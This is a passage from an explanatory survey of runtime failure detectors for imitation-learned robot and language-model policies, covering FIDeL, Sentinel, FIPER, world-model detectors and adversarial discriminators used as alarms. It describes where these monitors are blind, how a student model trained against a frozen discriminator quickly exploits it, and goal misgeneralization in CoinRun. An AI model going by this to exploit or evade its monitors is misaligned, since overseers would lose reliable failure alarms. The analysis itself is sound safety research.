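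FIDeL computes its novelty score by comparing new images with a memory of the demonstrations. A general-purpose vision network converts each patch of each image into a list of numbers, and FIDeL stores the average and spread of these numbers for every patch at every moment of the task. It compares a new image with each stored moment by matching their patches so that the total difference is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. The smallest total across all stored moments is the score. The best-matching moment also shows how far the task has progressed, and FIDeL sets its threshold according to that progress. FAIL-Detect instead compares runs by elapsed time, which can penalize a robot that is merely slow.

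If enough patches exceed their thresholds, the vision-language model receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from the demonstrations and a map of the suspicious patches. It then labels the anomaly as harmless or as a failure. Rolland and colleagues tested this on BotFails, a dataset they recorded by steering a robot arm through ten household and industrial tasks. Its anomalies include harmless ones, such as a person walking past in the background, and failures, such as a spilled cup. They added a soldering task that an imitator carried out on its own.

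Even without the filter, FIDeL separated normal from unusual images somewhat better than logpZO. Given one image of each sort, it ranked the unusual one higher 70.5 percent of the time on BotFails and 86.7 percent on soldering, against 65.2 and 82.6 percent for logpZO. The filter matters once harmless anomalies count as normal. On soldering, relabeling them lowered the share of normal images that FIDeL correctly left unflagged by 23 percentage points. With the filter on, the system had a better balance, catching 85.8 percent of failures while wrongly flagging 25.2 percent of the other images.

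The filter also dismissed a few real failures. It can only withdraw alarms that the novelty score has raised, so it can't catch failures that the score missed. It also takes a lot of computing, so a detector that raises alarms constantly would slow the system down. Because FIDeL matches each image to whichever moment fits best, it can overlook steps done in the wrong order, such as button presses.

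### How a density model can rate a strange image as likely

A check for novel inputs can fail even when it estimates p(o) directly. Rolland and colleagues report that flow models often give anomalous images a higher likelihood than normal ones.

The crude bell-curve model of Kieto's 27,648-number images shows how this can happen. Its most probable image has every number exactly at its average and would look like a featureless blur. Ordinary images differ from that blur in thousands of small ways, which raises their −log p by about 13,800 nats. If fog on the lens pulls every number halfway to its average, the squared deviations shrink to a quarter, and the foggy image becomes about 10,400 nats more probable than a clear one. It therefore gets a safer score than all of the training data, even though no camera in the recordings produced such an image.

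This is possible because each ordinary image is very improbable, but there are so many of them that together they take up almost all the probability. A detector can catch the foggy image by also flagging unusually high densities. FAIL-Detect's band has only an upper limit on its scores, so with a raw density score like lopO it would not flag the foggy image.

Densities also depend on how observations are measured. If a camera records the logarithm of brightness rather than brightness, the density at each value is multiplied by that brightness. This raises the density of bright images relative to dark ones, which can reverse which of two images has the higher density even though neither image has changed.

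In the tests by Rolland and colleagues, lopO ranked images correctly 58.3 percent of the time on BotFails and 76.2 percent on soldering, both 6 to 7 percentage points below logpZO. Xu and colleagues had expected lopO to do worse because computing it requires an integral that is hard to estimate with so many dimensions. The gap is therefore not clear evidence for the paradox.

### Familiar parts with an unfamiliar meaning

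*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) defines semantic anomalies as inputs whose parts are all familiar but whose combination misleads the system. For example, a Tesla driving behind a truck carrying traffic lights detected a stream of lights coming toward it, and other Teslas have braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The car's vision was arguably right each time, since the objects were traffic lights and a stop sign, so a check on the object detector would not flag a problem.

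The true p(o) is low for a truck carrying traffic lights, because hardly any recording contains one. But a score built on features that represent "truck" and "traffic light" separately will underestimate how rare the combination is, because each object is common on its own.

Elhafsi and colleagues recreated such scenes in a driving simulator, 16 with stop signs on billboards or posters and 18 with traffic lights on trucks. The car, which followed hand-written rules, stopped in dangerous places such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. Their monitor lists the objects in view and their locations ("near the road"), and twice a second queries a large language model about whether anything there could confuse the car. Its flagging of these anomalies mostly agreed with human judgment. The monitor was less useful for a learned robot-arm policy, whose failures were often too erratic to predict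 from a description of the scene.

An action-deviation check could help with the truck. Drivers often follow trucks on freeways and almost never stop suddenly behind one, so if the reference model also fails to detect what the truck is carrying, it will assign the stop a very low probability.

### A coin in the wrong place

Goal misgeneralization is a harder case, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but no longer does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first demonstrations, including one in CoinRun. In this video game, the player jumps over gaps and monsters to reach a coin, which is always at the far right during training. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent jumps over it and runs on to the right-hand wall.

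Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent could recognize that something was wrong and ask for help from a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. Under one set of rules, the first agent asked for help when it was unsure of its action. It mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

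Trinh and colleagues then tried novelty detection with Deep SVDD, which *YRC-Bench* (2025) also uses to decide when an agent should call an expert. Deep SVDD trains a network to place normal data close to a fixed point and scores new data by its distance from that point. They applied it to the game's images and separately to the agent's internal features. Both versions beat the uncertainty rules, though the image version only barely did. But over 1,000 levels, neither did better than asking at random moments, and with the internal features, the requests were unrelated to the coin's appearance in the middle of a level.

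To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more help-seeking rules directly on the levels with moved coins, although a real detector could not be trained this way. The rule that used the images triggered help requests in 11.4 percent of the moments when a coin was visible and in none of the others. The rule that used the agent's features triggered them in 6.1 percent of the moments with a coin and 13.4 percent of those without, mostly near ledges. The images contained the necessary information, but the features seemed to contain no trace of the coin. The agent had never needed to recognize coins, because running right was enough. The coin takes up so few pixels in the images that it barely changes a general novelty score.

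Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarizes the results of a larger, still unpublished follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, *Getting by Goal Misgeneralization with a Little Help from an Expert* (2026). In the follow-up, the expert kept control for the rest of the level once called. Neither an ensemble nor Deep SVDD beat a baseline that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to call the expert. The two best rules were simple. One called the expert when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and the other called the expert with a small fixed probability at every step.

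The fixed-probability rule probably works because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing, so it gets more chances to ask than one that has picked it up. Plaut points out that this succeeds only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wrong goal were fatal, many requests would come too late. Even the best rules achieved only moderate success.

These agents learned from rewards, but an imitator could have the same problem. If its demonstrators always ran to the right and the coin was always there, the recordings fit both "get the coin" and "reach the wall." A reference model trained on the same recordings may then fail to flag an imitator that runs past the coin, as it may with mistakes caused by any misleading cue.

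## Sentinel and FIPER: adding the robot's planned actions to the alarm

Because diffusion and flow-matching policies plan several movements ahead, a monitor can examine a bad action before it changes what the robot sees. Agia, Sinha and colleagues built such a monitor, Sentinel, in 2024, and Agia describes it again in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which combines a check on the plans with a novelty score. Both systems measure how well the plans agree with one another, but neither compares a plan with what a demonstrator would have done.

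### How STAC compares successive plans

In one of Sentinel's test tasks, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. It plans 16 movements, carries out 8 and plans again. The last 8 movements of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one cover the same period, so they should be similar if the policy is consistent.

Two single plans can still differ for a harmless reason. The policy draws each plan at random, so if it could go around an obstacle on either side, it may draw a left turn the first time and a right turn the second. STAC, the part of Sentinel that checks the plans, therefore draws a whole batch each time and measures the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one over the shared moments. It adds up these distances as the run goes on:

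η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

Here Dᵢ is the distance between the batches before and after the i-th replanning. STAC raises an alarm when η exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

A running total lets slight but constant jitter trigger an alarm even if no single distance is large. But the total also grows with the length of the run, and a failing robot usually keeps going until time runs out. Römer and colleagues found that running totals work much better on tasks where failed runs last far longer than successful ones, which suggests that the totals partly measure duration. Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 90 percent for STAC on the T-shaped block. Römer and colleagues got 71 percent on the same recorded runs when they added up only recent distances. Other settings also differed between the two tests, so run length may not explain the whole gap.

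### Robots that fail consistently

STAC can't detect a failure when a robot smoothly puts an object in the wrong place, or stops and stays where it is. Sentinel has a second monitor for such cases. It gives a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and has the model judge whether the robot is making progress. The model needs the video, because when Agia supplied only a single image, it classified every successful run as a failure. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia considers acceptable because a stalled robot seldom needs urgent help.

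Sentinel raises an alarm if either monitor does. Agia tested it on two simulated robots closing a box together and on a real robot pushing a chair under a table:

| Task | Measure | STAC alone | Video monitor alone | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | Failures caught | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Closing a box | Successes without an alarm | 94% | 91% | 87% |
| Pushing a chair | Failures caught | 80% | 90% | 100% |
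| Pushing a chair | Successes without an alarm | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The chair test had only ten failures and ten successes, so each run counts for ten percentage points. The box results give good reason to look at the robot's plans. The robots still closed 41 percent of the boxes with unfamiliar sizes. Three novelty scores raised an alarm in all of those successful runs, while STAC raised none in 93 percent of them.

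The failures in the box test were mostly erratic, which suits STAC. Agia also changed the box task and a task of covering an object in ways that mainly made the robots fail while behaving consistently. STAC alone caught 44 percent of these failures. In the rest, the robot's plans agreed with one another well enough not to trigger the alarm. Adding the video monitor raised detection to 93 percent, with 7 percentage points more false alarms.

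The video monitor checks the robot's progress against a written description of the task. Like the progress estimates in *Reward-DAgger*, it therefore raises no alarm when the robot succeeds in a way no demonstrator would.

### How FIPER works, step by step

FIPER doesn't use a language model, and it is meant to give a warning before the failure happens. At every replanning it does the following:

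1. The policy's own image encoder converts the observation into a short list of numbers, and random network distillation scores how unfamiliar these are. Römer and colleagues found that this worked much better than scoring the raw images, probably because the encoder discards details that don't matter to the policy.
2. The policy generates a batch of 30 to 256 plans, depending on the task. For each future moment in the plan, FIPER divides the space around the robot into cells and counts how many of the plans put the gripper in each cell. If p꜀ is the share of plans in cell c, the entropy at that moment is −Σ p꜀ log₂ p꜀. The action score is the sum of the entropies over all moments in the plan.
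3. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps, so that a brief spike doesn't set off the alarm.
4. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time.

The thresholds come from the robot's own successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds keeps the conformal guarantee on false alarms, because the combined alarm can't go off more often than either score's alarm would alone. If one score were enough to trigger the alarm, the false-alarm rate could be as high as the sum of the two individual rates.

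FIPER got its best results with a simpler threshold that treats each step separately. It is more sensitive but has no such guarantee.

### Entropy and variance when there are several good options

In the obstacle example, half the drivers steer left (−1) and half steer right (+1). Suppose a policy draws 32 plans there and each cell is 0.125 wide. The table compares four possible policies. Its last column shows −log p(a|o), which measures how improbable each steering value would be for the drivers.

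| The 32 plans | Variance | Entropy | Improbability for the drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steer left | 0 | 0 bits | 0 nats |
| 16 steer left, 16 steer right | 1 | 1 bit | 0 nats |
| Spread evenly over eight cells from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.08 | 3 bits | 4 to 11 nats |
| All go straight on | 0 | 0 bits | 11.8 nats |

If a policy has learned both swerves, its plans have a variance of 1, about twelve times that of the policy that scatters its plans around the middle. An alarm based on variance would therefore flag the good policy first. Entropy depends only on how many cells the plans occupy and how evenly, so two tight groups have an entropy of one bit however far apart they are, while the scattered plans have three bits.

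Römer and colleagues argue that entropy is also better than STAC for this kind of choice. Before the robot commits, its plans are split between left and right, but once it has started to turn left, they all go left. The two batches of plans differ greatly, so STAC's distance jumps even though nothing has gone wrong. The entropy falls from one bit to zero. Such jumps in successful runs raise STAC's threshold. In their tests, STAC caught only 9 percent of the failures in a block-sorting task and 35 percent in a stacking task, both of which give the robot several good options.

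Römer and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in entropy. If the demonstrators moved inconsistently, the policy's plans will vary widely even in successful runs. This raises the threshold, so the alarm misses more failures.

### Results on five tasks

The tests covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks into boxes by color, stacking blocks and pushing the T-shaped block) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). To provoke failures, the experimenters changed the sizes of objects or where they started. The figures below are balanced accuracies:

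| Task | Test runs | Novelty alone | Entropy alone | FIPER (both required) | logpZO | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 400 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Stacking | 800 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| T-shaped block | 300 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | 20 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Chair | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

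Requiring both scores works better on average than using either alone, but the gain over entropy alone is at most 0.01 in the three simulated tasks, which account for 1,500 of the 1,540 test runs. About four-fifths of the average gain comes from the chair task, which has 20 runs. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks, so all the figures somewhat overstate performance. The evidence for adding entropy to a novelty score is much stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

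### Requiring both alarms or accepting either

With the sensitive step-by-step thresholds, an alarm that required both scores to cross their thresholds caught 91 percent of failures and went off in 35 percent of successful runs. When either score could trigger the alarm, it caught every failure but also went off in 95 percent of successful runs.

Römer and colleagues take the 91 percent as evidence that most failures involve both unfamiliar observations and scattered plans. But the thresholds were so low that 35 percent of successful runs also showed both signs, which makes the result less striking. With a stricter conformal threshold, the "both" rule caught 72 percent of failures and passed 84 percent of successes. The "either" rule also performs less poorly with a constant conformal threshold, catching 93 percent of failures and passing 43 percent of successes. They suggest using the "either"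 rule where a failure could injure someone.

Sentinel can accept an alarm from either of its monitors because each one rarely goes off in a successful run. FIPER's novelty score, used alone, goes off in more than half of successful runs. Requiring a second score to agree is a reasonable way to reduce these false alarms, but FIPER then misses any failure that the second score doesn't flag.

### Unfamiliar successes and familiar failures

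To test whether their scores detect failure or only novelty, Römer and colleagues sorted the runs by outcome and by whether they had altered the setting. The informative comparison is between successes in altered settings and failures in unaltered ones. A score that measured only novelty would be higher for the successes, because their settings were less familiar, while a useful failure score should be higher for the failures.

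On average, both of FIPER's scores were clearly higher for the failures. This is encouraging, especially for the novelty score, which was higher despite the difference in settings. But "unaltered" refers only to the start of a run, and a novelty score can still rise because of a mistake's effects, as logpZO did when the nut slipped from the gripper. The average can also be high even if a sizable minority of failures score low.

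### Self-uncertainty is not action deviation

In the steering table, the policy that always goes left, as half of the drivers did, has zero entropy, and so does the policy that always goes straight and hits the obstacle. STAC can't separate them either, because each policy's successive plans agree. Only the column showing improbability for the drivers separates them, and computing it requires a reference model of the drivers.

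Action entropy and STAC are therefore self-uncertainty scores. They measure whether the imitator has settled on a course of action, and their thresholds reflect how settled it was in its own successful runs. FIPER doesn't need the demonstrations, which is convenient when the training data is unavailable, but this leaves it with no information about what a demonstrator would do.

A confident error in a familiar scene passes both of FIPER's scores. The "both" rule adds two further kinds of miss:

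- In an unfamiliar scene, the imitator may be confidently wrong, like the car that keeps its speed toward an overturned truck. Only the novelty score rises.
- In a familiar scene, the imitator may waver between good and bad actions. Only the entropy rises.

An "either" rule would catch these two but raise many more false alarms, and it would still miss the confident error in a familiar scene.

The experiments could have revealed some confident errors in familiar scenes. The three simulated tasks included 450 runs in unaltered settings, and the success rates imply that about 180 of them failed. FIPER missed a quarter of the failures in the sorting task and 16 percent in stacking. Some of these may have been confident errors in familiar scenes, but Römer and colleagues don't examine the misses or report separately how many failures the alarm caught in unaltered settings. They also labeled each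 run only by its outcome, so an odd action in a successful run counted as correct behavior, and an alarm there would have counted as false. The results therefore could not have revealed such actions.

Sentinel's tests come closer, because consistent failures are confident errors. STAC's 44 percent is direct evidence that a self-uncertainty score misses many of them. However, those failures mostly came from altered settings, so it is hard to tell how often an imitator makes confident errors in familiar scenes.

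### A surgical detector that checks what the actions lead to

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses the actions differently. Its world model, which predicts what a camera will show next, was trained on successful demonstrations of four tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. The model receives four recent images and the next four commanded movements. After these movements, the detector scores how improbable the resulting image is, using a reversed flow model as logpZO does. The alarm goes off if the score exceeds the highest from 19 successful runs.

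The product rule shows how this differs from an action-deviation check. Write o for the recent observations, a for the commanded movements and o′ for the image that follows:

p(a, o′|o) = p(a|o) p(o′|o, a)

An action-deviation check estimates the first factor, the probability that a demonstrator would give this command. Huang and colleagues' detector estimates the second, the probability of this result given the command. It detects when a needle slips or the arm doesn't move as commanded. If the robot gives an uncharacteristic command and the scene responds normally, the second factor can stay high.

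Huang and colleagues tested the detector on 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful ones. With a camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6 percent of failures with 2.5 percent false alarms. Without the commanded movements, it caught 83.4 percent. With a fixed camera, it caught about 46 percent with or without the commands. The choice of score also mattered. When they used the spread of the same world model's predictions as the alarm, a kind of self-uncertainty, it caught 4.1 percent of failures in the wrist view.

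FIPER's action entropy caught 29.4 percent of failures overall, but this varied widely by the kind of failure. It caught all 20 insecure grasps of the needle and none of the 20 cases in which the needle slipped. Huang and colleagues tested FIPER's two scores separately, but we can work out from their counts how an alarm requiring both would have done at the same thresholds. In the tissue task, the novelty score caught 38 of 40 failures in the wrist view, but the combined alarm would have caught none because entropy caught none. It would have caught at most one of the 20 insecure needle grasps, because novelty caught only one.

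This is partly due to the thresholds. When Huang and colleagues set them afterward to allow 5 percent false alarms, entropy detected 80 percent of the tissue failures. The robot also used a different type of policy from those in FIPER's tests, and its plans may vary less.

The detector did worst on position errors, such as holding a ring beside the post it should go over, catching 82 percent of them compared with at least 96 percent in every other category. This fits the product rule, because a robot that moves to the wrong place gets the result it commanded. The detector also caught 88 percent of the policy's natural failures, compared with 99 percent of those the experimenters induced by, for instance, pushing the tissue or altering the arm's movements. Most of the 320 failures were induced, so the overall figure probably overstates the detector's performance. Huang and colleagues add that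 if something has already gone wrong in the recent images, the next image may look like a normal continuation.

### Tests on vision-language-action models

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) also tested action entropy and STAC on two vision-language-action models, X-VLA and π0.5, which are far larger than the policies in the original tests. They used six real tasks and a simulated benchmark, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector.

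The results varied widely between models. In a task with a drawer, entropy scored 0.89 on X-VLA and 0.31 on π0.5. In the simulated benchmark, STAC averaged 1.00 on X-VLA and 0.45 on π0.5. An uninformative alarm's score equals the share of runs that fail, so results for different models are not strictly comparable. Even so, either score could do much worse on a new model than on the one where it worked.

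Seligmann and colleagues' own system has two parts. One measures how far the network's internal features are from those in the training data. The other compares single successive plans, which takes much less computation than STAC's batches. The system raises an alarm if either part does. They found that the two parts catch different failures. Comparing plans worked well when the robot made jerky movements. The feature distance tended to work better when the robot repeated a failed movement endlessly or fell back on a default action unrelated to the scene. The robot's successive plans are consistent in such failures, so a rule that required both signs would tend to miss them. They acknowledge that their system can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions if the network's features also look normal.

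Other researchers are still looking for better self-uncertainty scores. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) slightly alters the model's weights and measures how much the actions change. But *CalVLA* (2026) points out that a robot can keep issuing confident actions after a missed grasp, because imitating actions doesn't teach a model to predict whether it will succeed. The method therefore trains the model further on the outcomes of its own attempts, so that its confidence reflects its chance of success.

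Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, also use failure data, training a small monitor on the model's internal features from the moments before known failures. At equal false-alarm rates, it detected up to 30 percent more failures early than the best learned alternative. Such a monitor could learn to recognize some confident errors if its training data includes similar ones. But its labels record whether the task failed, so it still can't be used to determine whether a demonstrator would have acted as the robot did.

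## Discriminators trained by adversarial imitation

Most robot monitors judge a plan by its consistency, its consequences or the outcome of the task. A discriminator compares the imitator with the demonstrators directly, because it is trained to tell their behavior apart. Adversarial imitation already trains a discriminator, so it would be convenient if the same network could work as an alarm.

### How the two networks train each other

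*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) presents a method for training an imitator that has a fixed set of recordings, no reward and no way to ask the demonstrator for more. The method adapts generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes fake images while another learns to detect them.

In the imitation version, the discriminator takes an observation o and an action a and returns D(o,a), a number between 0 and 1. Ho and Ermon label the imitator 1 and the demonstrators 0, so a high D points to the imitator. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, use the opposite labels, which swaps D and 1 − D. With Ho and Ermon's labels, the two networks compete over this expression:

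E_imitator[log D(o,a)] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(o,a))] − λH

Each E is an average over that party's observations and actions. H measures how random the imitator's actions are, and λ sets how strongly training encourages randomness. Ho and Ermon left λ at zero in all but one of their tasks. The discriminator tries to increase the expression and the imitator tries to decrease it, in alternating steps:

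1. The imitator attempts the task, which yields a fresh batch of its observations and actions.
2. The discriminator takes a small step that raises D on the imitator's pairs and lowers it on the demonstrators' pairs.
3. The imitator takes a small reinforcement-learning step, with log D as the cost of each action. The costs of later steps count too, so an action that leads to places the demonstrators never went is expensive even if it looks normal.

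The third step is the main advantage over cloning, since it teaches the imitator to stay close to situations the demonstrators encountered. Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with trained programs as demonstrators. On humanoid locomotion, cloning never exceeded 60 percent of the demonstrator's performance, while the adversarial imitator matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried. But on a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations.

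### What the best possible discriminator measures

Write p for the demonstrators' probabilities, as before, and q for the imitator's. So q(o) is how often the imitator reaches o, and q(a|o) is the probability that it then takes action a. (Ho and Ermon give later steps slightly less weight, which doesn't affect the argument.) For any single pair, the discriminator's share of the expression is

q(o,a) log D + p(o,a) log(1 − D)

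The derivative with respect to D is q(o,a)/D − p(o,a)/(1 − D). Setting it to zero gives the best possible output:

D* = q(o,a) / (q(o,a) + p(o,a))

The odds D*/(1 − D*) are therefore q(o,a)/p(o,a). Applying the product rule to both parties and taking logarithms gives

log [D*/(1 − D*)] = log [q(o)/p(o)] + log [q(a|o)/p(a|o)]

D can be high because of either term on the right. The first, the visit term, is high in situations that the imitator reaches more often than the demonstrators do. The second, the action term, is high for actions that the imitator takes more often than the demonstrators do in the same situation.

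Using a density ratio solves two problems with the plain density score −log p(o,a). Ordinary variation between camera images can affect that score more than the action does, but it mostly cancels in the ratio because the demonstrators' and imitator's images vary in similar ways. The choice of units also cancels, since it changes p and q by the same factor.

But using ratios also changes what the score means. If the imitator and the demonstrators both take a bizarre action once in 10,000 decisions, the action term for it is zero, although an action-deviation check would flag it. And if the imitator always swerves left at the obstacle in the road, while only half the drivers do, D is 2/3 even though the swerve is ordinary.

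The discriminator can catch the averaging imitator, but an input-novelty check or a self-uncertainty score cannot. Suppose this imitator steers straight at the obstacle with a spread of 0.2, the same spread the drivers have around each side, and that the imitator and the drivers meet the obstacle equally often. At a = 0, the log-odds are 12.5, so D is about 0.999996.

### Separating the action from the situation

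Suppose an imitator drifts onto the shoulder of the road and spends a fifth of its time there. It therefore reaches fewer red lights than the drivers it learned from. The table shows the formula applied to two of its actions, with invented numbers.

| | Steering back from the shoulder | Accelerating at a red light |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in the situation, demonstrators | 2% | 5% |
| Share of time in the situation, imitator | 20% | 1% |
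| Probability of the action there, demonstrators | 95% | 1% |
| Probability of the action there, imitator | 95% | 5% |
| Visit term | +2.30 | −1.61 |
| Action term | 0 | +1.61 |
| D | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| D when both parties face the same situations | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The ordinary discriminator flags the correction on the shoulder, even though a driver would do the same there. It gives no warning at the red light, where the imitator is five times as likely as a driver to accelerate, because the imitator is rarely at red lights and this cancels out the evidence from its action.

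The last row comes from comparing the demonstrators and the imitator in the same situations. A builder can feed the demonstrators' recorded observations to the imitator, note what it would do, and train a discriminator to tell the recorded action from the imitator's action for each observation. Then q(o) = p(o), so the visit term vanishes and only the action term is left. This requires no driving, but it covers only situations in the recordings. The comparison has little data for the shoulder, where the demonstrators spent 2 percent of their time. To compare actions in the situations the imitator reaches when it drives, the builder needs the demonstrator again, as in DAgger.

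Alternatively, the builder could train a second discriminator on observations alone. Its log-odds estimate the visit term, which the builder subtracts from the full score to get the action term. At the red light this gives 0 − (−1.61) = 1.61, the correct value. In practice both scores contain errors. If the visit term is 12 nats, a 10 percent error in it is 1.2 nats, almost as large as the action term in this example.

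Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks to find out which design choices matter, including what the discriminator takes as input. Removing actions from the input made the imitators only slightly worse, and on a door-opening task with human demonstrations it made them better. This makes sense for training, because a robot's actions are soon reflected in its position. A discriminator can therefore train a good imitator while carrying little information about whether the current action suits the current situation.

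### Keeping the discriminator as an alarm

If the imitator becomes perfect, p and q are equal and D* is one half everywhere on the training distribution. The discriminator then flags nothing, which is correct as long as nothing changes. If someone later retrains the imitator, or a sensor starts to fail, the discriminator may not detect the change. At perfect imitation, a network that returns one half for every input, including nonsense, does as well as any other discriminator, so the training objective doesn't make it retain information about how the demonstrators behaved.

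In practice, training usually stops before that point, and a discriminator can still detect some of the imitator's past mistakes if its training data include earlier versions of the imitator. Suppose that early versions accelerated at red lights 2 percent of the time, while the demonstrators and the final version both do so 0.01 percent of the time. A discriminator trained against the final version alone assigns this action a D of one half. If half of its red-light examples from the imitator come from the early versions, the imitator's average rate is about 1 percent, and D rises to 0.99. This works only for mistakes that some version made.

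The formula gives 0/0 for a situation that neither party visited, such as the overturned truck, and for any action that both parties avoided throughout training. The discriminator still outputs a number in these cases, but the number depends on how the network extrapolates. A novelty score would at least tend to rise.

The findings of Orsini and colleagues give further reasons for caution, since builders tune a discriminator to help train the imitator. Its best learning rate was sometimes 100 to 300 times lower than the imitator's, which keeps it from adapting quickly. On harder tasks it also needed regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely. Orsini and colleagues suspect that it can still overfit to the demonstrations. An overfitted discriminator used as an alarm would accept the recorded actions but flag new ones that are just as characteristic.

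An imitator's skill is weak evidence that its discriminator learned much. Ho and Ermon's cost corresponds to a reward of −log D, which is always positive, so longer runs collect more reward. In tasks where the run ends when the robot falls over, this alone encourages the robot to stay upright. Orsini and colleagues found that the always-positive reward did much better than the other rewards on such tasks, and that its advantage disappeared once they corrected for the length of the runs. They conclude that much of the learning came from the bias toward longer runs rather than from imitation.

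Few studies appear to have directly tested an imitation discriminator as a runtime alarm. Even *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022), which is about safety, uses the discriminator to supply the training cost. The closest evidence comes from language models.

### Language models trained against a discriminator

A language model and its demonstrator can easily answer the same prompt. When they do, treating the prompt as the observation and the whole answer as the action makes the visit term vanish.

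*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this setup to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. The discriminator takes a prompt and an answer, and should score GPT-5-Chat's answer higher than the student's. With GPT-4o as the judge, the largest student averaged 52.1 on 500 held-out prompts, compared with 50.6 for the same model after cloning and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat.

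They also trained a discriminator on the outputs of a cloned student, froze it so that it stopped learning, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (pieces of words) that were nothing like GPT-5-Chat's. This problem did not appear over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training alongside the student.

This result applies to alarms because an alarm is normally a frozen discriminator. It shows that such a network can have large blind spots, and that an imitator can find them quickly if its training rewards a good score. An imitator that isn't trained against the alarm is under no pressure to exploit these blind spots and may never reach them. But an operator recreates that pressure by using the alarm to pick the best of many answers, or by retraining the imitator until the alarms stop.

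Another problem with using this discriminator as an alarm is that its scores would not be comparable across prompts. Its loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The best possible score for an answer y to a prompt x is log [p(y|x)/q(y|x)] + c(x), where c(x) can be any function of the prompt. A single threshold for all prompts therefore has no fixed meaning, even if the discriminator ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly.

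*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses expert answers to train a language model to reason, and the same model also serves as the discriminator, called a critic. In the first design, the critic judged one answer at a time. As the imitator approached the experts, the critic drifted toward random guessing, its signal faded, and training became unstable. Cai and colleagues fixed this by showing the critic an expert's answer and the imitator's answer to the same question, and by allowing it to declare a tie. They also kept all past answers in the critic's training data so that it would still recognize the imitator's old mistakes.

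The new design raised accuracy by 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle and 8.2 points on a set of math problems, compared with other methods that had no automatic answer checker. Using it as an alarm for departures from the demonstrators, though, would require an expert's answer to every question. When those answers are available, there is often little reason to run the imitator, so the design would suit occasional audits better.

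Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reused a critic after training. They expected that a discriminator trained to tell experts' solutions from the model's own would mostly learn to recognize writing style. They therefore labeled the model's solutions as good if they reached the expert's final answer, and expert solutions with inserted errors as bad, so that style no longer revealed the label.

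Using the critic to choose among 16 attempts improved the share of correct answers by up to 17.4 percentage points. The critic also located the faulty step in a solution with up to 86.1 percent accuracy. Both figures are best cases, but they show that a learned critic can be useful outside training. Training with a critic that scored every token sometimes gave poor results. One model trained this way solved 38.4 percent of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 85.8 percent when the critic scored only the end of each solution.

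The new labels also change what the critic detects. A correct solution is labeled good even if no expert would write it that way, so the critic detects bad reasoning and does not flag many departures from the demonstrators. Most users probably want this, but it means that the strongest evidence for reusing a critic comes from one that is no longer trained to distinguish experts from imitators.

Other language-model work uses discriminators to improve what a model writes. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier systems in which a small classifier reranks or steers a model's candidate outputs, and replaces the pair with a single model that plays both roles. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a small proxy to imitate a closed model until a discriminator can't tell their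 answers apart, then uses the proxy to estimate the closed model's uncertainty. The discriminator is uninformative by the end of training, but this does no harm because the method keeps the proxy instead.

### Christiano's evaluator

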